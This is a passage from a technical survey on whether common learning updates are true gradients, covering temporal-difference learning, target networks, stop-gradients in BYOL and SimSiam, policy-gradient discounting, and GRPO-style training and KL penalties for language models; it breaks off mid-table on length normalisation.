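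*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits a 1993 paper by Barnard with showing that TD learning is not true gradient descent. Karmakar (2020), in *Stochastic Approximation with Markov Noise*, gives the usual proof for the linear case. For a single move from features φ to features φ′, the two cross derivatives of the update differ by γ(φ′ᵢφⱼ − φᵢφ′ⱼ). Karmakar concludes that linear TD is not the gradient of any function. This conclusion is too general, because the difference changes sign for the reverse move and so averages to zero if the Markov chain is reversible.

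For reversible chains the result extends to neural networks. Ollivier (2018), in *Approximate Temporal Difference Learning is a Gradient Descent for Reversible Policies*, proves that the expected TD update is then exactly gradient descent on

½[(1 − γ)‖V_θ − V‖²_D + γ‖V_θ − V‖²_Dir]

The first norm is the average squared error of the value estimates. The second, the Dirichlet norm, is half the average squared difference between the errors at successive states. The full gradient of this function has terms for the change in the estimate at s and others for the change at s′. TD learning leaves out the terms for s′, but in a reversible chain both sets of terms have the same average. Ollivier considers reversibility restrictive because it requires that every move can be undone. It suits an agent that walks around a graph and chooses its next node, but not a game in which captured pieces stay off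 the board.

### Three states in a cycle

Suppose a policy cycles through three states in the order 1, 2, 3, with tabular values and γ = 0.9. The Jacobian is one third of the matrix with rows (1, −0.9, 0), (0, 1, −0.9) and (−0.9, 0, 1). The cross derivatives for the first two parameters are −0.3 and 0. Because they differ, the update is not the gradient of any loss.

The eigenvalues are about 0.033 and 0.483 ± 0.260i. All have positive real parts, so the estimates converge to the correct values. The average of the three errors shrinks at rate 0.033, while the differences between the errors rotate as they shrink at rate 0.483. By Bárta's test, the complex pair also rules out steepest descent in any metric that is continuous at the solution.

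The spiral is hard to see in practice. A full turn takes about 24 units of time, during which the differences shrink by a factor of about 120,000. The average error is still 45% of its initial size by then, so most of the training time goes into correcting an error that doesn't rotate.

### Why the estimates still converge

In *Temporal Difference Learning as Gradient Splitting*, Liu and Olshevsky (2020) explain the convergence of linear TD without needing a potential. Let θ\* be the rest point, and let S be the symmetric half of J. They call a linear field J(θ − θ\*) a *gradient splitting* of the quadratic

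f(θ) = (θ − θ\*) · S(θ − θ\*)

because half the gradient of f is S(θ − θ\*), and the field differs from it only by the rotational part. They prove that for TD learning

f(θ) = (1 − γ)‖V_θ − V_θ\*‖²_D + γ‖V_θ − V_θ\*‖²_Dir

Apart from the factor of ½, this is Ollivier's function with V_θ\* in place of the true values V. It is positive everywhere except at θ\*, provided the features are linearly independent. Along the training path,

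d‖θ − θ\*‖²/dt = −2(θ − θ\*) · J(θ − θ\*) = −2f(θ)

The rotational part contributes nothing to this product, so the squared distance to θ\* is a Lyapunov function: it falls until training reaches θ\*. The descent claim is true here, but we can't evaluate this function during training because we would already need to know θ\*.

The update and the true gradient can make different angles with the direction to the solution, although Liu and Olshevsky say the angles are the same. The components along that direction do match, once we restore a factor of ½ that their equation omits. In the three-state cycle, when the errors average to zero, the gradient of f points straight away from the solution, while the update field is 28 degrees off that direction. Their theorem assumes a chain without a fixed period, which excludes the cycle, but they note that they use this assumption only to define the long-run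 shares of visits and the rest point, and the cycle has both.

The splitting also helps explain why TD learning is slow when γ is close to 1. In the cycle, the average value converges at the slow rate, (1 − γ)/3. Liu and Olshevsky study a variant that estimates the average value separately. With T updates and step sizes proportional to 1/√T, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² appears in its error bound only in a term of order 1/T, which becomes negligible in long runs.

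The rotation comes from using estimates in the targets, known as bootstrapping, and it shrinks if the targets contain more real rewards. A family of methods called TD(λ) averages over targets that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on, with more weight on the distant ones as λ rises from 0 to 1. The expected update then has the Jacobian

ΦᵀD(I − γλP)⁻¹(I − γP)Φ

At λ = 1 the matrix reduces to ΦᵀDΦ, which is symmetric, and the update is gradient descent on the squared error. In the three-state cycle with λ = 0.9, the complex eigenvalues are already down to 0.349 ± 0.011i.

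Ollivier notes that when linear TD has too few features to represent V exactly, the θ\* it converges to generally does not give the closest function to V that the model can represent.

### Where TD learning diverges

The splitting argument works only if the data comes from the policy being evaluated. Reinforcement learning is often *off-policy*, meaning that one policy collects the data and another is evaluated. In that case D describes the first policy's visits, P describes the second policy's moves, and f can be negative.

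A two-state example, known as θ → 2θ, shows how this happens. The model gives the first state the value θ and the second the value 2θ. The first state leads to the second, and all rewards are zero, so the correct parameter is θ = 0. If we update only at the first state, with γ = 0.9, the estimate θ moves towards the target 1.8θ, so θ grows at the rate 0.8θ. If the second state leads back to itself, an update there shrinks θ at the rate 0.4θ, so training converges only if more than two thirds of the updates happen at the second state. Updating each state as often as the policy visits it would easily meet this condition, because the policy stays in the second state once it gets there.

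This update passes the symmetry test, as every one-parameter update does. When we train only at the first state, it is gradient descent on −0.4θ². That function has no minimum, so descending its gradient makes the estimates diverge.

Baird's example from 1995 has seven states, and Karmakar describes a version with γ = 0.99. In every state, one action leads to state 7 and the other to one of states 1 to 6 at random. The data come from a policy that takes the first action one time in seven, and the goal is to evaluate a policy that always takes it. The model has eight parameters, with V(i) = 2θᵢ + θ₀ for the first six states and V(7) = θ₇ + 2θ₀. All rewards are zero, so the correct values are all zero, and the model can represent them exactly. The parameters still diverge, even under the expected update, so sampling noise is not the cause.

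With the seven states equally weighted, the Jacobian is diagonalisable and all its eigenvalues are real, so rotation isn't the cause either. Two eigenvalues are negative, about −0.24 and −0.02. By the construction in the section on metrics, the update is natural gradient descent on a quadratic function with no lower bound.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits both Baird and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) with showing that linear semi-gradient methods can diverge. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also showed that a non-linear model can diverge on data from the right policy. We can build such a case on the three-state cycle. Let all rewards be zero, and let a model with one parameter give the states the values

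e^(θ/10) cos θ, e^(θ/10) cos(θ + 2π/3), e^(θ/10) cos(θ + 4π/3)

The expected update is dθ/dt = 0.317e^(θ/5), so θ always increases and, starting from θ = 0, reaches infinity after about 16 units of time. Gradient descent on the true squared error would decrease θ and bring the values towards zero. Rotation causes the divergence in this example, because it pushes the estimates round the origin, and under this model they can move in that direction only by spiralling outwards.

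The linear guarantee doesn't cover deep reinforcement learning, which uses non-linear networks and often off-policy data. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (2026) claims to give the first proof that the final weights converge for semi-gradient TD in the mean-field regime, which describes very wide networks. The proof covers two-layer networks with noise added to the updates, so it doesn't explain why the deep networks used in practice usually remain stable.

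### Holding the target still with a second network

A target network is a second copy of the weights, θ′, which the program uses to compute targets and updates more slowly than the main, *online* weights. Lee and He (2019), in *Target-Based Temporal-Difference Learning*, write the loss for a fixed copy as

ℓ(θ; θ′) = ½ E[(E[r + γV_θ′(s′)] − V_θ(s))²]

where the inner average is over the next state and reward. With θ′ frozen this is ordinary supervised regression, and the online update is a gradient. The program then copies θ into θ′ at intervals, or moves θ′ a small fraction of the way towards θ after each step.

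Suppose training on the three-state cycle runs to completion before each copy. If the old copy's errors are (e₁, e₂, e₃), the new copy's errors are 0.9 × (e₂, e₃, e₁). Each stage minimises a fixed loss exactly, but the errors move round the cycle from one stage to the next. They shrink by 10% each time, so the estimates converge.

If θ′ moves continuously, it counts as a parameter too, and the joint update generally fails the symmetry test. In the linear model, the cross derivatives between the two sets of weights are −γΦᵀDPΦ in one direction and a constant multiple of the identity in the other. Lee and He still prove that this version converges to the same θ\* as ordinary TD, for linear models trained on data from the policy being evaluated. In their simulations, target networks learned more slowly at first but had smaller errors and lower variance in the long run.

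A target network doesn't stop the θ → 2θ example from diverging. With updates only at the first state, training moves θ to 1.8θ′, where θ′ is the target network's parameter, so each copy to the target network multiplies that parameter by 1.8. This suggests that target networks help by making targets less erratic rather than by removing the cause of divergence.

### Following a true gradient

The obvious alternative is to remove the stop-gradient and minimise the *Bellman error*, which is ℓ(θ; θ), with the target differentiated too. Baird proposed this as the residual method. It is true gradient descent on a function that cannot be negative, so it can't diverge in the way his seven-state example does. But it can be slow, as the rates for the three-state cycle show:

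| Method | Rate at which the average error shrinks | Rate at which differences between errors shrink | Rate of rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD | 0.033 | 0.483 | 0.260 |
| TD(λ) with λ = 0.9 | 0.175 | 0.349 | 0.011 |
| Gradient of the Bellman error | 0.0033 | 0.903 | 0 |

Following the true gradient removes the rotation, which did little harm, but corrects the average error ten times more slowly than TD does. For this cycle the slowdown is a factor of 1/(1 − γ), so it would be 100 for γ = 0.99.

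The residual method also has a sampling problem, because its gradient multiplies two averages over the possible next states. An unbiased estimate needs two independent next states from the same starting point, and Lee and He consider drawing both hardly practical in most real applications. Using one next state for both averages minimises the average squared TD error instead. For fixed rewards, that error exceeds the Bellman error by γ² times the average variance of V_θ(s′), so training favours value estimates that vary too little. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a remedy by Antos and colleagues, who fit a second function to the expected next value and use it to subtract the variance. This gives a minimax problem with two sets of parameters.

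Gradient TD methods follow the gradient of the *projected* Bellman error. This measures the distance from V_θ to the closest function to its targets that the model can represent. For a linear model it equals

(b − Jθ) · C⁻¹(b − Jθ), with C = ΦᵀDΦ

This objective is zero at the TD rest point. In the θ → 2θ example it is 0.64θ², so gradient descent on it takes θ to the correct value of zero.

To avoid inverting C, these methods train a second vector w to track C⁻¹(b − Jθ). In GTD2, w moves along b − Jθ − Cw and θ moves along Jᵀw, so θ follows the true gradient only while w stays close to its target. The combined update has cross derivatives −Jᵀ and J. In a gradient field these would be transposes of each other, but here they have opposite signs, so the combined update has a rotational part.

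A version for neural networks uses second derivatives, but Ollivier warns that it can stop at a local minimum whose meaning is unclear.

Recent experiments don't settle whether the true gradient is worth using. Elelimy and White test two semi-gradient algorithms, AC(λ) and Q(λ), and two based on gradient TD, ARC(λ) and QRC(λ). All four are streaming algorithms, which learn from each observation as it arrives. With a new optimiser, they match or outperform earlier streaming methods, and in most environments they do at least as well as PPO, which stores its data. The main comparisons test the optimiser and the effect of storing data, so they don't isolate the effect of the true gradient. They show that gradient TD is practical with neural networks, but not that practitioners lose much by using semi-gradients.

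### Learning images from a copy of oneself

In self-supervised learning, a network learns to represent images without labels. One approach takes two altered views of the same image, such as different crops, and trains the network to predict its representation of one view from the other. A network that outputs the same vector for every image makes this prediction perfectly but learns nothing about the images, which is called *collapse*.

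*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub et al., 2020) introduced BYOL, which avoids collapse in practice without comparing different images. An online network with an extra predictor at the end is trained to match the output of a target network. The target's weights ξ are a slowly moving average of the online weights θ, and a stop-gradient blocks derivatives through the target. The idea came from an experiment in which the target was a fixed random network. A linear classifier trained on the random network's representation reached 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but one trained on the representation of a second network, which had learned to predict the random network's output, reached 18.8%. With a moving target, BYOL reached 74.3%.

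Grill and colleagues hypothesised that no loss exists for which BYOL is gradient descent on the online weights θ and the target weights ξ jointly. They also gave a reason why collapse might be unstable. If the predictor is always optimal, the online network follows the gradient of the variance that remains in the target's output once the online network's output is known. A constant online output carries no information about the target, so it can't reduce this variance. Changing ξ to reduce the variance would make the target's output constant, but BYOL moves ξ towards θ instead.

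SimSiam, from *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (2020), drops the moving average and uses the online network as its own target, still behind a stop-gradient. Its loss is the negative cosine similarity between prediction and target, so the lowest possible value is −1. With the stop-gradient, the network reached 67.7% accuracy on ImageNet. Without it, and with nothing else changed, the loss quickly reached this minimum, but accuracy fell to 0.1%, no better than guessing among the thousand classes.

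The predictor also matters. SimSiam's loss is symmetric, with each view predicting the other. According to *A Survey on Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2023), without a predictor, the stop-gradient doesn't change the direction of this loss's gradient, and the representations collapse. The direction stays the same because the derivatives that the stop-gradient removes from one half of the loss reappear in the other half, which is similar to Ollivier's argument for reversible chains.

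*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs* (Tian, Chen and Ganguli, 2021) proves that removing the stop-gradient causes collapse in a linear version of SimSiam. The weights then follow dW/dt = −H(t)W, where W is written as one long vector and H(t) is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues. If the smallest eigenvalue of H(t) stays above some positive number, W goes to zero. Weight decay ensures that it does, because it adds a positive multiple of the identity to H(t).

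### Whether some other objective exists

A model with two weights shows both what the stop-gradient does and why no potential exists. Let the encoder multiply its input by a and the predictor multiply the result by b. The two views are numbers x and y, with average squares of 3 and an average product of 2. The written loss is half the average of (bax − ay)², plus a weight-decay penalty of 0.05(a² + b²). With a stop-gradient on ay, the update field is

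F(a, b) = (ab(3b − 2) + 0.1a, a²(3b − 2) + 0.1b)

The cross derivatives are a(6b − 2) and a(6b − 4). They differ by 2a, so F has no potential.

Training with the stop-gradient from a = b = 0.1 keeps the two weights equal and takes both to 0.612. The written loss increases throughout, from 0.014 to 0.351. Gradient descent on the written loss from the same start takes both a and the loss to zero, so the model can learn only if the written loss increases.

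Ponce, Terver and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dual Perspectives on Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* that, for a much wider class of networks, the stop-gradient update is "in general" not the gradient of any smooth function. They assume a squared loss with weight decay, and smooth encoders and predictors whose last layers are linear. The possible exceptions are data that happen to make the cross derivatives match, but an arbitrarily small change to the data would make them differ again.

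They present this as a proof of the BYOL hypothesis, but their calculation sets the target equal to the online network, and the hypothesis is about θ and ξ jointly. In the linear case, a shorter argument covers the joint update. The derivative of the target's update with respect to the online weights is a non-zero constant. The derivative of the online update with respect to the target's weights is zero when the predictor's weights are zero. The two therefore can't be equal everywhere, as they would have to be if the joint update were the gradient of a single loss.

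The theorem rules out a potential, but not a Lyapunov function, which only has to fall during training. In the two-weight model, the Jacobian at (0.612, 0.612) has real, positive eigenvalues of about 1.02 and 0.20. Some function therefore falls during training near that point, and to first order the update is steepest descent on it in a suitable metric. Nobody has shown whether a useful Lyapunov function exists for BYOL or SimSiam as a whole.

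Ponce and colleagues state that if training with a stop-gradient or moving average converges, it generally doesn't converge to a collapsed solution. Their proof shows only that, after a small change to the data, there are rest points that are neither collapsed nor critical points of the written loss. It doesn't show that training reaches them, and for linear networks zero weights are also a rest point. In the two-weight model, the weights go to zero even with the stop-gradient if they start at a = b = 0.05 instead of 0.1.

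Simulations of linear networks with a single input show the same split. In 10,000 trials with random starting weights and data, every run converged, but 18% of the runs with a stop-gradient and 7.2% of those with a moving average collapsed. So the stop-gradient makes learning possible but does not guarantee it. By contrast, Ponce and colleagues prove that gradient flow on the written loss with weight decay always collapses in the linear case.

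They also trained a video model for 300,000 steps. The written loss reached its lowest value early in training, and the weights didn't settle. Classification accuracy rose at first under both methods, then levelled off with the moving average and declined with the stop-gradient. The best checkpoint couldn't have been picked from the loss or the size of the updates, so anyone training such a model has to test the representations directly. The SimSiam experiments, for example, tracked the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier throughout training.

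## Policy gradients, from textbook discounting to language models

Policy-gradient methods train the policy itself instead of an estimate of its future reward. They start with a suitable function to optimise, the expected return J(θ), but the update that programmers use may not follow its gradient. In this section, training moves along +F because the aim is to raise the return.

### The discount factor that most programs leave out

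Let J_γ(θ) be the expected return when rewards are discounted by γ from the start of the episode. The policy gradient theorem gives its gradient:

∇J_γ(θ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ∇log π(Aₜ | Sₜ)]

Here Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and action at time t, and π(a | s) is the policy's probability of action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking a in s and following the policy afterwards. The discounting in Q starts at time t, and the outer γᵗ discounts the result back to the start of the episode.

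Programmers usually keep the discount inside Q and leave out the outer γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, the outer factor is 0.0066 at step 500, so an agent that kept it would learn almost nothing from the later part of a long episode. Nota and Thomas asked whether the update without the outer factor is the gradient of some other objective. Their proof, in the version revised in October 2026, uses two states and two parameters.

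An episode starts in state 1. Action a₁ leads to state 2, and a₂ ends the episode. In state 2, a₁ earns a reward of 1, a₂ earns nothing, and both end the episode. The policy picks a₁ with probability σ(θ₁) in state 1 and σ(θ₂) in state 2, where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Without the outer discount, the expected update is

F₁ = γσ′(θ₁)σ(θ₂)

F₂ = σ(θ₁)σ′(θ₂)

The derivative of F₁ with respect to θ₂ is γσ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), and that of F₂ with respect to θ₁ is σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂). They differ by (1 − γ)σ′(θ₁)σ′(θ₂), which is positive for all parameter values when γ is below 1. F therefore fails the mixed-partials test everywhere and has no potential on any region, however small.

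At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 with γ = 0.9, the update is (0.1125, 0.125) and its cross derivatives differ by 0.00625. Its first entry equals that of the discounted return's gradient, (0.1125, 0.1125), and its second equals that of the undiscounted return's gradient, (0.125, 0.125).

This failure does no harm, because the return still rises throughout training. F is the gradient of the undiscounted return σ(θ₁)σ(θ₂) with the first entry multiplied by γ, so training is natural gradient ascent on that return in a constant metric. Training is therefore scalar-reducible in the weak sense.

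### A missing derivative

Nota and Thomas also rewrite the update in a form that shows where the asymmetry comes from:

F = Σₛ d(s)∇V(s)

V(s) is the discounted value of state s. The weight d(s) is the probability of starting in s plus (1 − γ) times the expected number of later visits. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, proves that Σₛ d(s)V(s) is exactly the undiscounted return J, whatever the value of γ. The product rule then gives

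∇J = Σₛ d(s)∇V(s) + Σₛ V(s)∇d(s)

The usual update contains only the first sum. Leaving out the outer discount therefore has the same effect as putting a stop-gradient on the state weights d in the undiscounted return. In the two-state example, the first entry of the missing term is 0.0125, the difference between 0.125 and 0.1125.

Omitting the term can also reverse the direction of training. In Nota and Thomas's second example, one parameter sets the probability p of choosing a₁ in every state, and γ = 0. In the first state, a₁ earns 1 and a₂ earns −1. In the second, a₁ earns −2 and leads to a later reward of 100, while a₂ earns 2 and leads to −100. Always choosing a₁ is best with or without discounting. But with γ = 0, Q contains only the immediate reward, so the first state contributes 2p(1 − p) to the update and the second contributes −4p(1 − p). The total is −2p(1 − p), so p falls towards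 zero. The discounted return approaches −1 and the undiscounted return approaches −99, the lowest possible value of each.

This update has only one parameter, so it passes the symmetry test. It is gradient ascent on −2p, so training has a single objective, but it is the wrong one. Including the outer discount would have given the second state zero weight and made p rise. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and say that long episodes give similar examples with γ at 0.99 or higher. The example also needs one parameter to control several states, as happens in any neural network.

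Nota shows that the missing term is at most a constant times 1 − γ, and that training approaches stationary points of the undiscounted return if γ rises to 1 quickly enough as the step size shrinks. This supports using a high γ, but the constant grows with the number of states, the size of the rewards and the policy's influence on later visits, and could be very large in a long task. Nota adds that standard networks rarely meet the theorem's smoothness condition.

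### Eight algorithms and the limits of the theorem

Nota and Thomas checked the eight policy-gradient algorithms in stable-baselines, a popular software library. All eight omit explicit weighting by the outer discount, and only one of the eight papers points this out. The A3C and ACKTR papers make false claims about which gradient their updates estimate. The SAC paper overstates the case for reading its update as maximising average reward. Nota and Thomas also call passages in three other papers misleading.

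Nota and Thomas's theorem concerns the expected update on fresh episodes from the current policy, with exact values of Q, so it doesn't cover all eight algorithms as run. It leaves out stored data, bonuses for random behaviour, natural-gradient rescaling and the errors of a critic trained by temporal differences. Omitting the outer factor also makes no difference in some problems, such as those where every episode lasts one step and the only factor is γ⁰ = 1. Methods without the factor often work well, and Nota and Thomas regard the reason as an open question.

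### Language models and right-or-wrong answers

When a language model answers a question, its whole response can be treated as a single action that ends the episode. The outer discount is then irrelevant, and the objective depends on how the program weights the responses. Davis and Recht (2025) derive this objective in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* for tasks in which a checker marks each answer right or wrong.

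Let p be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. The program samples N answers, gives answer yᵢ a weight Zᵢ, and updates the model along the average of Zᵢ∇log π(yᵢ). Suppose that s of the other N − 1 answers are right, and that Zᵢ is b_s if yᵢ is right and a_s if it is wrong. Since π∇log π = ∇π, the right answers contribute b_s∇p on average. The wrong answers have total probability 1 − p, so they contribute −a_s∇p. Averaging over s gives the expected update

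κ(p)∇p, with κ(p) = Σ_s (b_s − a_s) C(N − 1, s) pˢ(1 − p)^(N−1−s)

where C(N − 1, s) is the number of ways to choose s answers out of N − 1. The factor κ depends on the parameters only through p. If h is a function with h′ = κ, the chain rule turns the update into ∇h(p). Averaged over prompts, training is gradient ascent on the mean of h(p), so the gradient claim is exactly true for any group size.

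REINFORCE, the oldest policy-gradient method, gives right answers weight 1 and wrong answers weight 0, so h(p) = p. A form of rejection sampling averages ∇log π over only the right answers and skips the prompt if there are none, which makes h close to log p.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which is widely used to train reasoning models, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If rewards are 0 or 1 and the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the average and standard deviation in a large group are close to p and √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting p doesn't change the expected update, because the mean of ∇log π is zero. The expected update is therefore approximately ∇p/√(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p.

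The weight κ(p) shows how strongly each method responds to a small change in p:

| Method | h(p) | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 2 | 3.3 | 10 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | a polynomial | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| Rejection sampling, groups of 16 | close to log p | 2 | 8.1 | 14.9 |
| Exact log-likelihood | log p | 2 | 10 | 100 |

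The rows for groups of 16 come from Davis and Recht's formula, without the small constant that programmers add to the standard deviation. The arcsine describes GRPO poorly on hard prompts at this group size, because GRPO's weight can't exceed √(N − 1) as p approaches zero. With groups of two, the weight is 1 for every p, so GRPO has the same objective as REINFORCE.

*Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that, excluding groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, GRPO's expected update is the ideal gradient times a factor that depends on p.

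### Does the choice of transform matter?

For a single prompt, the choice of h doesn't affect the best policy, since every increasing h is highest at p = 1. Davis and Recht add that a sufficiently flexible model could reach p = 1 on every prompt, and they see no reason to prefer any transform to p itself.

With shared parameters and limited training, the same change to the model can raise the sum of one transform and lower the sum of another. Suppose a change raises p from 0.50 to 0.53 on one prompt and lowers it from 0.02 to 0.01 on another. The sum of the two probabilities rises by 0.02, but the sum of 2 arcsin √p falls by about 0.02, so the change would lower the objective of large-group GRPO.

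*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) explains GRPO differently, treating the division by the standard deviation as a step size adapted to the curvature of the ordinary objective. Its proof assumes that an update on one question leaves the model's performance on the others unchanged. Under that assumption, both explanations are correct, because ascent on the arcsine objective raises every p. When an update on one question affects others, as in the example, an update that raises one objective can lower the other.

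Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, found the arcsine independently and cover more algorithms. They write the update as ω₊(p) times the average of ∇log π over right answers, minus ω₋(p) times the average over wrong ones. For large groups the objective F(p), which they call a surrogate reward, satisfies

F′(p) = ω₊(p)/p + ω₋(p)/(1 − p)

For GRPO, both ω's are √(p(1 − p)), which gives the arcsine again. They leave the effects of small groups to future work, but Davis and Recht's polynomial already gives these effects when the weights depend only on the number of correct answers.

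The formula can also be used in reverse, to derive the weights from a chosen objective. Thrampoulidis and colleagues add an entropy term, λ[−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)], to discourage the model from fitting its training prompts perfectly. With λ = 2, the resulting objective is highest at p ≈ 0.76, where the model gets nearly a quarter of its answers wrong.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for log p, the objective of ordinary supervised learning. Its method, MaxRL, starts from the expansion

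log p = −Σₖ (1 − p)ᵏ/k

and keeps the first N terms when there are N samples. More samples then bring the objective itself closer to log p, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce the noise. The paper contrasts this exact match with Davis and Recht's large-sample limits. But its basic estimator is the same as their rejection sampling, and their finite-sample formula gives the same objective up to a constant. The practical version of MaxRL subtracts a baseline and keeps N − 1 terms.

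New experiments suggest that the transform matters in practice, though all the comparisons come from one group. On generated mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze outperformed RLOO, a version of REINFORCE with a baseline, which had 128 attempts per maze. On a fixed set of grade-school mathematics problems, MaxRL improved more slowly at first but overtook the other methods after about 30 passes through the data. With language models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, it matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks.

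All of these derivations require right-or-wrong rewards. If the rewards are graded, their mean m no longer determines their standard deviation. For a single prompt and a large group, GRPO's expected update is ∇m divided by the standard deviation. This is a gradient only where the gradients of the mean and the standard deviation are parallel, and they may not be.

### Several steps on old samples, and clipping

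The recovered objective also requires fresh samples for every step. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which GRPO builds on, usually takes several steps on each batch. It corrects for the policy's movement with the ratio ρ of a token's current probability to its probability when sampled. For each token it maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

The advantage A measures how much better the outcome was than a baseline, and the clip function keeps its argument between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. This expression changes with each new batch, but while the batch stays fixed it is an ordinary function of θ, and Nota and Thomas point out that their theorem doesn't contradict this.

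To separate the effect of old samples from that of clipping, take GRPO with one ratio for the whole response, no clipping and a large group. For one prompt the batch objective is then

(p − p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀))

where p₀ is the success probability at the time of sampling. Each step still raises p. With many prompts, training raises a weighted sum of success probabilities, and the weights stay frozen until the next batch. A prompt that improves from 0.01 to 0.1 within the batch keeps its weight of 10 when the arcsine objective would give it 3.3. The update over a whole batch is therefore not exactly a gradient of the arcsine objective, but the difference shrinks with the distance that the policy moves.

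Clipping does nothing on the first step, when every ratio is 1. Later it removes the gradient for tokens in good responses whose probability has risen enough, and for tokens in bad responses whose probability has fallen enough. Each token now has its own multiplier, so the update is no longer a function of p times ∇p. Pang, Luo and Jin (2025) note in *TIC-GRPO* that a token in a bad response keeps its full ratio if its probability has risen, however large that ratio is. They also note that the average of ∇log π over clipped tokens is generally not zero, so subtracting a baseline changes the expected update, which it does not do on fresh samples.

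A similar problem arises when one program generates the responses and another computes the gradients. Even with identical weights, small numerical differences can make the sampling probabilities μ differ from the training probabilities π. The expected update is then the average of R∇log π under μ, where R is the reward. Its Jacobian contains the average of R times the outer product of ∇log μ and ∇log π, which is guaranteed to be symmetric only if the two gradients agree. The expected update may therefore not be the gradient of any loss, but this calculation does not estimate how large its rotational part is in a real run.

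### How the KL penalty is differentiated

Many training runs penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a coefficient β times the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖π₀), which is the average of log(π/π₀) over the model's own responses. The expected reward minus this penalty is a well-defined function of θ, but its gradient is difficult to estimate from samples.

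*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two estimators of the KL divergence between π and π₀. With r = π₀/π, K1 is −log r and K3 is r − 1 − log r. Both are correct on average over fresh samples. Programmers can subtract the estimate from the reward, behind a stop-gradient, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. According to Lambert, PPO traditionally puts the estimate in the reward, and GRPO puts it in the loss. The choice changes the objective, because differentiating the estimate on fixed samples ignores how the samples depend on θ.

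For a response of a single token, each combination is still an exact gradient, though only one is the gradient of the intended penalty. The last column gives Shah and colleagues' results from training 7- and 8-billion-parameter language models on mathematics problems:

| Estimator and place | Penalty whose gradient it gives, for one token | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL(π‖π₀) | Stable |
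| K1 in the loss | None: the average gradient is zero | Unstable |
| K3 in the reward | KL(π‖π₀) − KL(π₀‖π) | Collapse |
| K3 in the loss | KL(π₀‖π) | Stable |

The third row suggests why training collapsed. If the reference gives two tokens equal probability, moving the model from 50/50 to 90/10 lowers the penalty from 0 to −0.14. The penalty falls without limit as one token's probability goes to zero, so minimising it pushes the model away from the reference. Putting K1 in the loss has no effect on average, but it adds noise, which could explain the instability. Both failures can occur without a rotational part.

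With longer responses, K3 in the loss stops being a gradient. Suppose the model continues past the first token with probability σ(θ₁) and then says yes with probability σ(θ₂), while the reference's probabilities are q₁ and q₂. The expected gradient of the penalty is

(σ(θ₁) − q₁, σ(θ₁)(σ(θ₂) − q₂))

The cross derivatives are 0 and σ′(θ₁)(σ(θ₂) − q₂). At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 with q₂ = 0.9, they are 0 and −0.1. They differ because the policy determines how often the second token occurs but the update treats that frequency as fixed, which is the same cause that Nota and Thomas found. Even so, the penalty's update is zero only where the model matches the reference, and Shah and colleagues found training with it stable.

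They also found that K1 in the reward, the only unbiased choice of the four, produced models that did better on the training task and on other tasks. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, recommends it for the same reason and says that nearly every GRPO implementation uses K3 in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proposes differentiating ½(log r)² instead, which gives the right gradient on average on fresh samples. This still leaves out a token's effect on later tokens when it is applied to each token separately.

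All four combinations are biased on old samples. Reweighting by the ratio for the whole response would correct the bias, but Shah and colleagues warn that this has high variance for long responses. They nevertheless found that a KL penalty can stabilise training on very old samples.

### Dividing by the length of the response

Davis and Recht's GRPO formula omits a step in the original algorithm, which averages over the tokens of each response and so divides the response's total contribution by its length ℓ. With this division, the update is no longer the gradient of any function, even with fresh samples, no clipping and no KL penalty.

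For any quantity f that depends only on the response, the average of f∇log π is ∇E[f]. With the mean reward p as a baseline and no division by the standard deviation, the expected update for one prompt is

F = E[((R − p)/ℓ)∇log π] = ∇E[R/ℓ] − p∇E[1/ℓ]

Using the group's own average as the baseline only multiplies this by (N − 1)/N. The first term is a gradient. In the second, p varies with θ, and the cross derivatives of F are equal only where

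(∂p/∂θᵢ)(∂E[1/ℓ]/∂θⱼ) = (∂p/∂θⱼ)(∂E[1/ℓ]/∂θᵢ) for every i and j

So F has no potential unless ∇p and ∇E[1/ℓ] are parallel everywhere, or one of them is zero.

In a small example, a model gives the right answer with probability σ(a) and, independently, a response of length 1 with probability σ(b) or length 2 otherwise. Then E[1/ℓ] is (1 + σ(b))/2 and the update is

(σ′(a)(1 + σ(b))/2, 0)

At a = b = 0 the cross derivatives are 1/32 and 0. Training still raises p, though the speed depends on the typical length, so the descent claim holds.

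When length and correctness are related, the update can lower accuracy. Suppose a model has one logit (an adjustable score that sets a probability) for each of three responses:

| Response | Length in tokens | Probability | Relative change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, short | 50 | 0.05 | +4.75 |
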